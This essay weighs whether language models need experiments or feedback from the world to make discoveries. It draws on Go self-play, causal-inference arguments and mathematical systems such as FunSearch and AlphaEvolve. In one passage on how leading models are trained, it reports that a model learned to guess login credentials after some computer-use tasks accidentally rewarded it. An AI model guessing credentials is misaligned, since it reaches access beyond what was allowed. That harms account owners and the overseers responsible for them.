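# Does discovery need experiments? Language models trained on text and systems that learn from feedback

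## The claim that discovery needs feedback from the world

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text from a very large amount of human writing. Some researchers hold that such a program cannot discover much, because it learns what people have written about the world and never tests an idea against the world itself. If they are right, more text and larger models will not be enough for scientific discovery, and these programs will also need experiments or another way to test ideas.

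The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel put the question behind this view to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, in a 2023 interview. Patel asked why models that had more or less memorised the whole of human knowledge had not made even one new connection that led to a discovery. He said that a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two different things cause the same symptom, and see a cure. Amodei agreed that the models had made no big discovery. He thought this was mostly because they were not yet skilled enough, and he expected their skill to rise as they grew, but he granted that their greater knowledge should perhaps have helped already. "I don't really have an answer to that," he said. *Dwarkesh's Question*, a February 2025 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, brought the question to a wider audience and added that Patel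 had still heard no good answers.

The premise is now out of date, at least in mathematics. *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries*, a 2025 commentary from the American research organisation RAND, found no case of a language model producing a new conceptual idea comparable to August Kekulé's ring structure for benzene. The writer guessed that pure mathematics would come first, since a computer can check a proof. By September 2026, a new OpenAI model had helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, according to the company's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The question now is what language models need to make discoveries, and in which fields they can get it.

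In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the machine learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that a system that learns only from human data, however sophisticated, becomes an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge. To get further, they argue, it needs feedback from the world. Here, "feedback from the world" means any result that the learner does not control, such as a measurement, the outcome of a game, the output of a program, or the verdict of a proof checker.

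### How a language model learns

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. This repeats over a vast quantity of text, and it can teach the model more than it seems to. In the same interview with Patel, Amodei gave the example of a story where Mary leaves an item in a room and Chuck removes it while she isn't looking. To predict what follows, a model has to keep some track of what Mary believes. But the text is fixed in advance, so the model's outputs have no effect on what it reads next.

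In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the system tries something, the attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from people, who compare two answers and pick the one they prefer, or from a verifier, a program that automatically checks or scores a proposed answer. For example, if the task is to write code that sorts a list, the model might produce fifty attempts. A computer runs each one against test cases, and training strengthens whatever led to the attempts that passed. Nobody has to know a good solution beforehand. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean can serve as the verifier, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before.

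Both of these happen before anyone uses the model. At run time, when the trained model is working on a task, it may simply answer, or it may work as an agent. An agent is a language model that uses tools in steps. It runs code or orders an experiment, then uses the result to choose its next step. Its weights normally stay fixed throughout, but a surprising result can still change what it does in the rest of the task.

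The leading models of 2026 learn from feedback as well as text. Anthropic's system card (the technical report that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes pretraining followed by further training, which included reinforcement learning on coding and computer-use tasks. Some of the computer-use tasks accidentally rewarded guessing login credentials, and the habit spread to similar tasks. This is clear evidence that the model had learned from the results of its actions. OpenAI also says it used reinforcement learning to train GPT-6 Astra. A discovery by one of these models therefore cannot by itself refute a claim about systems that learn only from text. One would also need to know what feedback the model had received, and when.

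### Silver and Sutton's reasons

Silver and Sutton claim that imitating humans "in isolation" has not produced superhuman intelligence across many important subjects and probably cannot. They argue that most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model has already gone into training or soon will. They add that none of this data contains new theorems or scientific breakthroughs. The second point is true by definition, but it proves less than it appears to, because existing records may well contain everything from which a new theorem follows. The cure Patel imagines would likewise follow from what is already recorded.

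Silver and Sutton's argument about rewards is stronger. When an expert judges a model's proposal before anyone tries it, training can only favour ideas that the expert already finds plausible, even if others are better. They instead want "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of trying an idea. People can still provide these rewards. If an assistant proposes a cake recipe, a report from somebody who ate the cake is a grounded reward, while an expert's verdict on the recipe alone is prejudgement.

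The echo-chamber argument rests on a thought experiment. A system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by spirits. With data from 1,000 years ago it might appeal to God, and with data from 300 years ago to Newton's mechanics. In each case, according to the argument, people got beyond the old way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. This history is broadly right, but it shows only that somebody had to interact with the world, not that the thinker who made the advance also had to gather the results. A language model is trained on the results of many experiments that other people ran.

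Silver and Sutton cite systems that have already learned from feedback. AlphaZero found new strategies in chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for formal mathematics, started from about a hundred thousand proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by working against a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Neither system got its feedback from a laboratory. Silver and Sutton count AlphaProof as support for their thesis, but someone who uses "world" to mean only physical nature will say that it made discoveries without feedback from the world. Much disagreement about the thesis is over this definition. Silver and Sutton also define learning broadly. A footnote allows a system to adapt "by any means", including adjustments within a single task that leave the weights unchanged, so an agent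 that runs code and corrects itself already partly fits their description.

Sutton made a stronger claim in an interview that Patel published as *Richard Sutton* in September 2025. He said that language models mimic people, who have a model of the world, but don't have one themselves. They can predict what a person would say, he argued, but not what will happen. He also argued that they have no goal outside the text, so nothing makes one output right and another wrong, and that without some ground truth they can't have knowledge. Patel replied that imitation gives a model a reasonable starting point, because a pretrained model gets some answers right some of the time and reinforcement learning can build on those successes.

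Sutton rejected this more forcefully than his argument supports. He conceded that starting from human knowledge isn't bad in principle, but argued from the history of AI research that people who start that way tend to get locked into the approach and lose to methods that learn from experience. AlphaProof, the leading example in his own paper with Silver, seems to fit Patel's description rather well, since it learned from human proofs first and from experience afterwards. Sutton also made an exception for mathematics. He said that finding a proof is more like computing the consequences of assumptions, while the empirical world "has to be learned". Successes in mathematics therefore do little to undermine his view, and stronger evidence against it would have to come from chemistry, biology and other empirical sciences.

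A rival answer to Patel's question leaves experiments out almost entirely. In the essay *LLM Daydreaming*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern suggests that models, unlike human researchers, cannot learn once their weights are frozen and do no background thinking. The proposed remedy is a loop that repeatedly draws random pairs of concepts from a store, has one model look for a connection and a second judge it, and saves the good ones as material for further pairs. Almost all pairs would be worthless, so the process might cost up to twenty times as much as ordinary use. If such a loop produced real discoveries, Silver and Sutton would be wrong about a large class of them. But this kind of search tends to find ideas that the judging model wrongly approves, so Gwern also wonders whether some outside authority would have to review the ideas before the system saved them, which would be a milder form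 of feedback.

### Four readings of the claim

The claim that language models cannot discover because they never test anything can mean at least four things, and these have different remedies. Suppose a chemist asks a model how to make a compound nobody has made before.

The model may lack *unrecorded evidence*, which somebody knows but which never reached the text the model learned from. For example, another laboratory may have tried a similar reaction last year and found that it failed whenever the glassware was damp, but never reported this. Better records would fix that without the model running any experiments.

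*Unmeasured facts* are a more fundamental gap. If nobody has measured a new compound's melting point, even a complete archive won't contain it. A model might still infer it from known chemistry, with varying accuracy, and much of the dispute is about how many unmeasured facts can be inferred this way. Where inference fails, somebody has to measure the fact, though it doesn't have to be the model.

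Sutton criticises *imitation training*, which rewards a model for reproducing what people wrote, whether or not it is correct. If forty papers repeat the same wrong reaction temperature, pretraining favours that temperature, even if other results in the same papers could expose the mistake. More imitation training won't fix this, but a different score might, such as one that depends on whether the reaction works.

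Finally, the model may have *no chance to test ideas at run time*. For example, it might propose a synthesis that would fail at the second step and never receive the result. An agent connected to a laboratory avoids this problem even if it was trained only on text, while a model trained with extensive reinforcement learning still has it when a user wants one answer and gives it no tools.

A single case can count against one of these readings without counting against the others. If a model finds a new proof in one sitting, without tools, then it did not need to test ideas at run time, but the proof doesn't show whether a model can learn the practical details of laboratory work without experiments. If the model had already been trained with reinforcement learning, the proof also isn't evidence that imitation training would have been enough.

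### What observation alone cannot establish

The most rigorous argument for the claim concerns cause and effect. In *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, Karthik Duraisamy (2025) argues that larger models trained on more data can learn any pattern in the data, but will still learn only correlations. Scientists need to know what happens when they deliberately change a system, and this knowledge, he writes, has to come from interaction with the world or with a reliable causal model of it. He draws on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes three levels of causal ability: seeing that things go together (association), knowing what a change would lead to (intervention), and working out what would have happened if something had been different (counterfactuals).

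A small example shows why observing a system is not always enough to predict what happens when someone changes it. Two switches, X and Y, are each on half the time and agree 80% of the time. Both are therefore on in 40% of cases, both are off in 40%, and each of the two mismatches occurs in 10%. At least three mechanisms produce these figures. X may be a coin flip that Y copies correctly 80% of the time. Y may be the coin flip, and X the copy that is correct 80% of the time. Or X may always match a hidden coin flip that Y matches 80% of the time, with neither switch influencing the other.

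| Mechanism | Chance that Y = 1 when one sees X = 1 | Chance that Y = 1 when one sets X to 1 | Chance that X = 1 when one sets Y to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Y causes X | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| A hidden factor drives both | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Someone who only watches gets the figures in the first column, which are all the same. A million observations can't distinguish "X causes Y" from "Y causes X" any better than ten can, because both mechanisms give every observation the same probability. Setting X by hand quickly distinguishes them. If X causes Y, Y should come on in about 16 of 20 trials, and a result of 16 is about 47 times as probable as it would be if Y caused X. A result of 10 is about 87 times as probable if Y causes X than if X causes Y. Distinguishing the second mechanism from the third requires setting Y as well. With extra assumptions about the form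 of the mechanism, observation can sometimes reveal the direction of cause, but in general it can't.

The argument is sound so far, but it runs into trouble when applied to text, because people often write about interventions. Anyone who reads "we switched X on twenty times and Y came on in sixteen of them" and has reason to believe it gets the whole 47-to-1 advantage. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, make this point against Pearl, who had written that a system which only optimises some property of observed data stays at the level of association. They note that the data in a scientific paper do not become mere observations because one reads the paper instead of writing it. Reading static text is passive, but much of the text on the internet records people acting on things, as in experiments and debugging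 sessions, often with explanations.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

A record of past interventions can tell a model about the systems they were performed on, but discovery requires finding out about new ones. Lampinen and colleagues went further and asked whether a system can learn how to experiment just by imitating others. They first argue, on theoretical grounds, that a strategy such as "change every variable once and note what happens" is a fixed routine that a learner can copy without understanding the system it is experimenting on. Second, once the routine is complete, the learner has all the information it needs to reach a goal, so nothing in principle prevents it from using that information well.

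Their first test used systems of five variables, A to E, with a new set of causal links in every episode. The learner had five moves to set variables and watch the effects, and then had to make a given variable as large as possible. It trained only by imitating an expert that did this almost perfectly. The researchers excluded from the training data any system in which D influenced E, even indirectly. In the test, D lay on the strongest route to E. The learner still earned close to the maximum reward, and its choices matched the expert's better than they matched any of four simpler rules, two of which relied on correlations. In another version, only five of ten variables mattered in each episode. The learner also learned to experiment on just those five, even in combinations that had never appeared in training.

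The researchers then tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only on next-word prediction. In a text game, one property of objects (colour, shape or texture) secretly determined the reward, and the model could alter objects to find out which. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which the answer was always one of two properties. Chinchilla could handle games where the answer was the third property, but only if the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning.

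These results show that a system can learn how to find causes even if it learns passively. It can pick up the habit of experimenting from accounts of experiments, much as a student can from a textbook. This only somewhat weakens the reading about imitation training, because the five-variable learner imitated a near-perfect expert rather than text from the internet. The researchers expect systems that also train actively to develop sturdier strategies.

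The experiments were also far easier than research. The learner received a complete list of variables and an action for setting each one, whereas a scientist often spends years working out what the variables are. Chinchilla chose from a list of options, using prompts that the researchers had selected because they worked well on the other two properties. It had also already been trained on plenty of text about colours and shapes.

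The study supports the part of the claim about testing ideas at run time. Every success depended on the learner being able to act during the test, and in a follow-up experiment, watching without intervening was not enough. The links among the five variables were new in each episode, so no amount of training data could have contained them. The learner changed D, looked at E, and so found that D affected E.

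## Go: strategies found by self-play

Go is the clearest example of machines finding new ideas through feedback, because the feedback was just who won. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no computer can check every continuation. Chess programs long relied on rules of thumb that experts wrote for judging positions. Nobody could write good rules for Go, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, so programs had to learn them from games.

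### How AlphaGo chose a move

DeepMind's AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional at the full game of Go without a handicap. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how it was built. The researchers first trained a policy network, which takes a board position and gives a probability for each legal move, to imitate human players. It learned to predict the human move in 30 million positions from an online Go server, and was right 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier program. This stage closely resembles the pretraining of a language model, which learns to predict words instead of moves.

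The team then copied the network and improved the copy by self-play, using reinforcement learning in games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After a win, training made all the moves the copy had played more likely, and after a loss, less likely. The copy eventually beat the original imitator in more than 80% of games.

A value network learned to predict the winner from a single position. The team first trained it on human games, but there were too few of them, so the network memorised the results and its error on new games was about twice its error on games it had seen. The team then generated 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play, and training on these made the two errors almost equal.

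During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks in a tree search, which explores possible continuations one simulation at a time. At each position in a simulation, it follows the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that have gone through move a, P(a) is the probability that the policy network gives the move, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries for all moves from that position. The constant c sets how much the search explores. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo scores it by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game played to the end. It then uses that score to update Q for every move along the way. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

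The search therefore starts with moves that people would play, but goes on to try others. Suppose the policy network gives one move a probability of 30% and another a probability of one in 10,000, and both look equally good so far. The search will try the unlikely move after it has tried the likely one about 3,000 times. If the unlikely move then does well, its Q rises and the search returns to it.

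The imitation network worked better in the search than the copy trained by self-play, even though the copy was stronger. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people choose a range of promising moves, while self-play settles on a single best one. But self-play gave better results for judging positions. The program that made the discoveries used human data mainly to suggest moves and feedback to evaluate them.

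### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the right-hand side of the board. The British Go Association's report on the match, *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, calls this move the apparent turning point. Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, says in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that professional commentators first took it for a mistake, but that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place to win.

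After the match, Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at one in 10,000. A system that only imitated people would almost never have played it. AlphaGo played it because its simulations and its value network, trained on the results of self-play, rated the move much more highly than human play would suggest.

But a low probability doesn't make a move good, and humans can find unlikely moves too. Lee's 78th move in the fourth game had the same one-in-10,000 probability, and it led to his only win. A single move is also weak evidence of a new strategy. AlphaGo's successors provide much better evidence.

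### Starting from the rules alone

AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, learned without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started it with random weights and the rules. A single network gives both p, a probability for each move, and v, a prediction of the result between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. Before each move of a self-play game, the program runs 1,600 simulations using this network. The share of tries that each move receives becomes a new set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than p because the search has looked ahead. When the game ends, the rules give the actual result, z. Training then adjusts the weights, θ, to reduce

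(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² penalises wrong predictions of the winner. If the network predicted 0.8 and lost, the penalty is 3.24, but if it won, the penalty is only 0.04. The middle term is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search, so the network learns to suggest immediately the moves that the search needed 1,600 simulations to find. The term with the constant k keeps the weights small, which discourages memorising. The better network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats with nothing from outside the program except the rules and the results they determine.

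After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master. Starting from human games clearly hadn't stopped AlphaGo Master from becoming superhuman, since it had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Its loss to AlphaGo Zero seems to support Sutton's view that starting from human knowledge holds a system back, but the match doesn't isolate the effect of the human games, because AlphaGo Master also used hand-designed features that AlphaGo Zero lacked.

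Another comparison better isolates the effect of imitation. The researchers trained a network of the same design on human games and tested how well each network predicted professionals' moves. The human-trained network predicted 54.3% correctly and AlphaGo Zero 49.0%, yet AlphaGo Zero was beating the human-trained player within its first 24 hours of training. Predicting experts' moves and playing well are therefore different skills, as critics of imitation training argue. The human-trained network learned from amateurs' games, which may explain part of the gap in playing strength, but AlphaGo Zero also became much stronger than the professionals.

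AlphaGo Zero even predicted the winners of professional games better, with an error of 0.177 against 0.207 for the other network. These figures come from the paper's table, but its text gives the opposite result. This comparison is less fair, because the researchers gave very little weight to predicting the winner when they trained the other network.

Go players study joseki, standard sequences of moves in the corners. AlphaGo Zero discovered five that are common among professionals, then came to prefer variations that no professional had known. Since it had never seen a human game, this suggests that people had learned something true about Go but had also missed a good deal. AlphaGo Zero was late to understand ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, although human beginners learn them early.

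Silver and colleagues measured how much AlphaGo Zero depended on testing ideas during a game by making its network play its most probable move without any search. The network alone scored 3,055 on the Elo scale, and the complete program scored 5,185. A lead of 200 points on this scale means winning about three games in four. The network alone was almost as strong as the first AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion Fan Hui. Training by feedback had therefore taught the network to play very well without search, but the program needed to search during the game to be superhuman.

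AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none against Stockfish, a champion chess program. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. Through self-play, AlphaZero independently found the twelve most popular human openings.

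### What players learned from the programs

In 2017 Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, lost 3–0 to AlphaGo Master. Afterwards he said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go" (quoted in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*). If he was right, people should have been able to improve by studying the programs.

Human Go players improved after AI programs became available, according to evidence described in *Computers and chess masters*, a review of how AI has changed elite play. Choi and colleagues found that the quality of human moves was fairly stable until early 2017, when a free AI Go program came out. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and by two points in less than two years, with the largest gains among younger players. Players may have improved for unrelated reasons, but Shin and colleagues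 found a comparison group in the Korean army. Go players who had no access to the program during their service didn't improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did.

According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Shin and colleagues (2023) found that human openings became more innovative between 2018 and 2021 while the moves improved. New moves also tended to be better ones after the programs arrived. This is weaker evidence of human creativity than it sounds, because researchers usually judge the quality of a move with a Go program, so players who copied the moves the program rates highest would score well on both novelty and quality. Copying probably explains much of the change. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes an analysis of 300 years of games in which human moves gradually came to match those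 of an AlphaGo Zero-like program, with a steep rise after 2017. Players had therefore been moving towards the program's style long before anyone built it.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero that seemed to go beyond human chess knowledge, and chose positions to illustrate them. Four top grandmasters studied these positions and got better at solving them. Four players are too few to show how large the benefit is or how much came from practice. Still, the result is some evidence that AlphaZero had found ideas people can learn, as well as moves that happen to work.

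### Where self-play failed

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang and colleagues trained an attacker solely to beat it. The attacker learned from the results of repeated games against a frozen copy of KataGo and eventually won 97% of the time. Amateurs could still beat the attacker easily, as Tseng, McLean and colleagues note in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

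The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo wrongly evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. More computation at run time didn't prevent this, and the attack still worked when KataGo ran up to ten million simulations a move. One of the researchers learned to use the attack without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs.

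Tseng and colleagues then tested three repairs. In the first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, a small share of self-play games, initially 0.08%, started from hand-written positions that contained such rings. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker and a new attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. For the third, they built a Go program that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's usual type of network, which works outwards from small patches of the board. KataGo's developer suspected that KataGo's network had learned a local test of safety that fails for large groups.

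| Repair | Against the earlier attacks | Against a newly trained attack, at 65,536 simulations a move |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from hand-written positions | Never lost to the original attacker | Lost 56% of games |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Lost a low single-digit percentage | Lost 42% of games |
| A different kind of network | Lost 2.5% to the original attacker, at 512 simulations | Lost 78% of games |

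New attacks often took little computation. One used less than 5% of the computation that had gone into training the program from the arms race, and beat it in 81% of games at 512 simulations a move, though it rarely won when the program searched much longer. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring. An exception got KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, when the rule against repeating a position prevented it from recapturing.

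The failure of the third repair makes self-play a likely cause, although Tseng and colleagues don't rule out a more general weakness of neural networks. When both players share a misjudgement, neither exploits it, so the games rarely contain the losses that would correct it. The lack of such losses can't be the full explanation, because the arms race contained plenty of them and the program still failed to learn a general defence that a novice can pick up from a short explanation.

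Feedback from the world is therefore less of a safeguard than its supporters sometimes suggest. A learner with a perfectly reliable score can still keep a false belief if its own choices seldom test that belief. Scientists have the same problem if they only run the experiments that their theory makes interesting. The attacker also found KataGo's mistake through feedback, but it had a different opponent and a different aim. For this reason, Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a wider variety of strategies.

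### From Go to science

Hassabis writes that he knew the technology was ready for science the moment AlphaGo won. He reasons that a program able to search the enormous number of possible Go positions could also help with the complexity of the physical world. But many problems have large search spaces, and Go has other features that made its search space manageable.

Most importantly, Go's rules are exact, so a program can calculate the position that follows any move and test ideas without physical experiments. In terms of the four readings, Go has no unmeasured facts, because everything about the game follows from the rules, even if nobody has worked it out yet. It belongs with mathematics, which Sutton treated as an exception. By contrast, a chemist's idea about an unknown compound depends on facts that self-play can't reveal.

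A computer can also play games of Go much faster than a laboratory can run experiments. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, and a single laboratory bench running one-hour experiments day and night would need about 560 years to run that many. Every game also has a clear winner, whereas a failed reaction in a laboratory may mean that the idea was wrong or that the glassware was damp. To ensure a clear winner, AlphaGo Zero trained with a special scoring system, because the usual human conventions don't give a definite score if play stops before the borders are settled.

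Other features of Go turned out to matter less. Its board is symmetrical and its rules are the same everywhere on the board, which suits the networks AlphaGo used, but AlphaZero also mastered chess and shogi, which lack these properties. The inference from Go is therefore strongest where a computer can check results exactly and with little computation, as with formal proofs and some kinds of program. It is much weaker for the rest of science. AlphaFold, the first scientific success on Hassabis's list, learned to predict protein structures from laboratory measurements, not from self-play.

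Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, has a different objection, which would apply even if experiments were free. In *The Einstein AI model*, he calls move 37 a "straight-A student answer" to the question posed by the rules of Go. He argues that an achievement on Einstein's level would be more like inventing Go, a comparison he has since repeated (Fortune, 2025). He says great scientists question what everyone accepts, as Copernicus did, and ask what nobody else has thought to ask. Hassabis now largely agrees, and writes that true invention would mean creating a game as deep and elegant as Go.

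Wolf is right that AlphaGo couldn't choose its own question, but his argument doesn't distinguish between rejecting what the training data suggests and setting a new goal. AlphaGo did the first with move 37. It had learned from human games that hardly anyone would play that move, but played it because its own results favored it. It had no ability to set a new goal.

Much of science needs only the first. Wolf's examples include the use of CRISPR, a bacterial immune system, to edit genes. Biologists already wanted to edit genes, so this was arguably a brilliant move in a game they were already playing. A cure for a known disease, the kind of discovery Patel asked about, would be another. Wolf could reply that most scientific progress comes from the rare discoveries that change the question, perhaps one or two a year by his count. To learn to produce good new questions, a system trained like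 AlphaGo would need some way to score them. For a new board game, the obvious test is whether people still want to play it years later.

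## Mathematics: from scored search to proofs from a single prompt

A computer can check an idea in mathematics without a laboratory, as it can in Go. But mathematics has no equivalent of winning the game, and there is no obvious way to score an unfinished proof. The first systems to make mathematical discoveries with a language model avoided this difficulty by working only on problems where a computer can measure how good an answer is.

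### Programs that a computer can score

One such problem concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of lists of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For n = 2, the lists 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. Adding 22 would break the rule, because 00, 11 and 22 add up to 3 in both positions. Mathematicians know the size of the largest cap set only up to n = 6, and for n = 8 there are far too many collections to try them all.

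Google DeepMind's FunSearch found a bigger cap set for n = 8 than any known before. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. People first write a program that starts with an empty collection and repeatedly adds the highest-priority list that breaks no rule. They leave out the function that assigns the priorities, and the language model writes it.

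In each round, the system picks two earlier versions of this function, favouring those that scored well, and puts them in a prompt with the worse one first. The model then writes a third version. The system runs this new version and discards it if it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid answer. Otherwise it stores the function with its score, which is the size of the cap set it produces. FunSearch keeps several populations of programs so that the search doesn't get stuck. Every four hours it wipes the worse half of the populations and restarts each with a good program from a surviving population.

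FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists using around a million samples from the model. The previous record was 496, according to *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024). Only four of 140 runs reached 512. The model's weights stayed fixed throughout, and nobody had trained it on the problem.

It is unclear how much the model contributed. Romera-Paredes and colleagues themselves regard it as a source of varied programs "with occasionally interesting ideas", and think it made little use of information about the problem. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) classes the method as enumerative search, in which a computer generates candidates and tests each one. The computer scientist Ernest Davis thought the excitement was unwarranted (*Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, 2024). But the model did more than change code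 at random, because a genetic algorithm that used random changes failed to find some of the same objects.

People helped FunSearch with another problem, how fast the largest cap set grows with n. Its size grows roughly like Cⁿ, and FunSearch raised the proven lower bound on C from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning program and noticed that it treated the positions in a list symmetrically. They restricted the search to symmetric solutions, which raised the bound to 2.2202. A later system, *X-evolve* (2025), raised it to 2.2203. The true value of C could still be as high as 2.756.

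FunSearch fits one part of the claim about feedback very well. Its model was trained to imitate text and code, and it made a discovery once a computer could test its ideas at run time.

### AlphaEvolve and what each part of the loop adds

DeepMind's next system, AlphaEvolve, uses the same loop with stronger models. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system can edit whole files of code, while FunSearch changed a single function of 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve also needs only thousands of samples instead of millions and, unlike FunSearch, benefits from a larger language model. A better model therefore seems to reduce the number of ideas a system has to test.

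AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a faster way to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. The ordinary method for two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying that trick twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for the 4-by-4 case. AlphaEvolve found a procedure that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers. When this procedure is applied repeatedly to blocks of larger n-by-n matrices, the number of multiplications grows like n^2.792, compared with n^2.807 for Strassen's method.

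Mathematicians already had theoretical methods with much lower exponents, and AlphaEvolve has since helped improve those too. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), AlphaEvolve rewrote a program that searches for a lower exponent, and each run took about five hours. The researchers then recalculated the final bound with exact fractions, because a rounding error could have produced a good score for a false result.

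Novikov and colleagues tested the parts of AlphaEvolve by removing them one at a time. They used two tasks, faster matrix multiplication and the kissing problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. One version always gave the model the original program instead of the best programs found so far. Others removed the background information from the prompt, stopped the model from improving its own instructions, limited the changes to one part of the program, or used only a small model. Every version did clearly worse than the full system. The drop in the first version shows that the model built on its earlier successes and didn't just make many independent guesses. But every version kept the scoring program, so the tests don't show how the model would have done without it.

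*CodeEvolve* (2025), which tested a similar open-source system, suggests that the more elaborate parts mainly save effort on easy problems and matter more on hard ones. The task was to pack circles into a square. With 26 circles, a naive baseline matched the full system's result but needed more than twice as many evaluations. With 32 circles, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's result.

Someone also has to define the score, because AlphaEvolve can't decide what counts as success. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting their goals before it produced valid solutions. AlphaEvolve also can't take on tasks that need manual experiments.

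### From scores to proofs

Romera-Paredes and colleagues thought proving theorems was beyond FunSearch, because a proof checker only marks a proof right or wrong and can't show whether one failed proof came closer than another. Reinforcement learning can overcome this if the problems vary in difficulty, because a model that learns from solving the easier ones can gradually solve harder ones. OpenAI was doing this with a Lean prover in 2022, as described in the post *OpenAI Solves (Some) Formal Math Olympiad Problems*. Each new proof became training data, which helped the prover find harder ones. Researchers call the general method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

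By July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model could write olympiad proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. It solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Scientific American reports that it had no internet access and no mathematical software to check its work. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the team relied on general reinforcement learning methods that it expected to work outside mathematics too. On the hardest problem, the model's output stated that it had no solution, so it had apparently learned to do some of the checking itself.

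Olympiad problems have known solutions, so solving them was not yet discovery. But in May 2026, another internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture, so a system that only repeated the most common opinion in its training text would have tried to prove it. The model used ideas from algebraic number theory, a distant field that no one had successfully applied to this problem. The mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation" (*Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Quanta Magazine).

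Amateurs were also solving Erdős problems with public models. Liam Price, who had left university without a degree, would ask a chatbot for a solution, have a fresh copy check it, and repeat this until the solution seemed to work. The second copy is a weaker check than Lean because it may make the same mistakes as the first. It can still help, since finding an error in a proof is often easier than writing the proof.

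Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but finding out whether it is new requires a search of the literature. On Christmas morning in 2025, Price and a friend, Kevin Barreto, announced a solution to Problem 333. A few hours later, someone pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the problem in 1977.

### The results of October 2026

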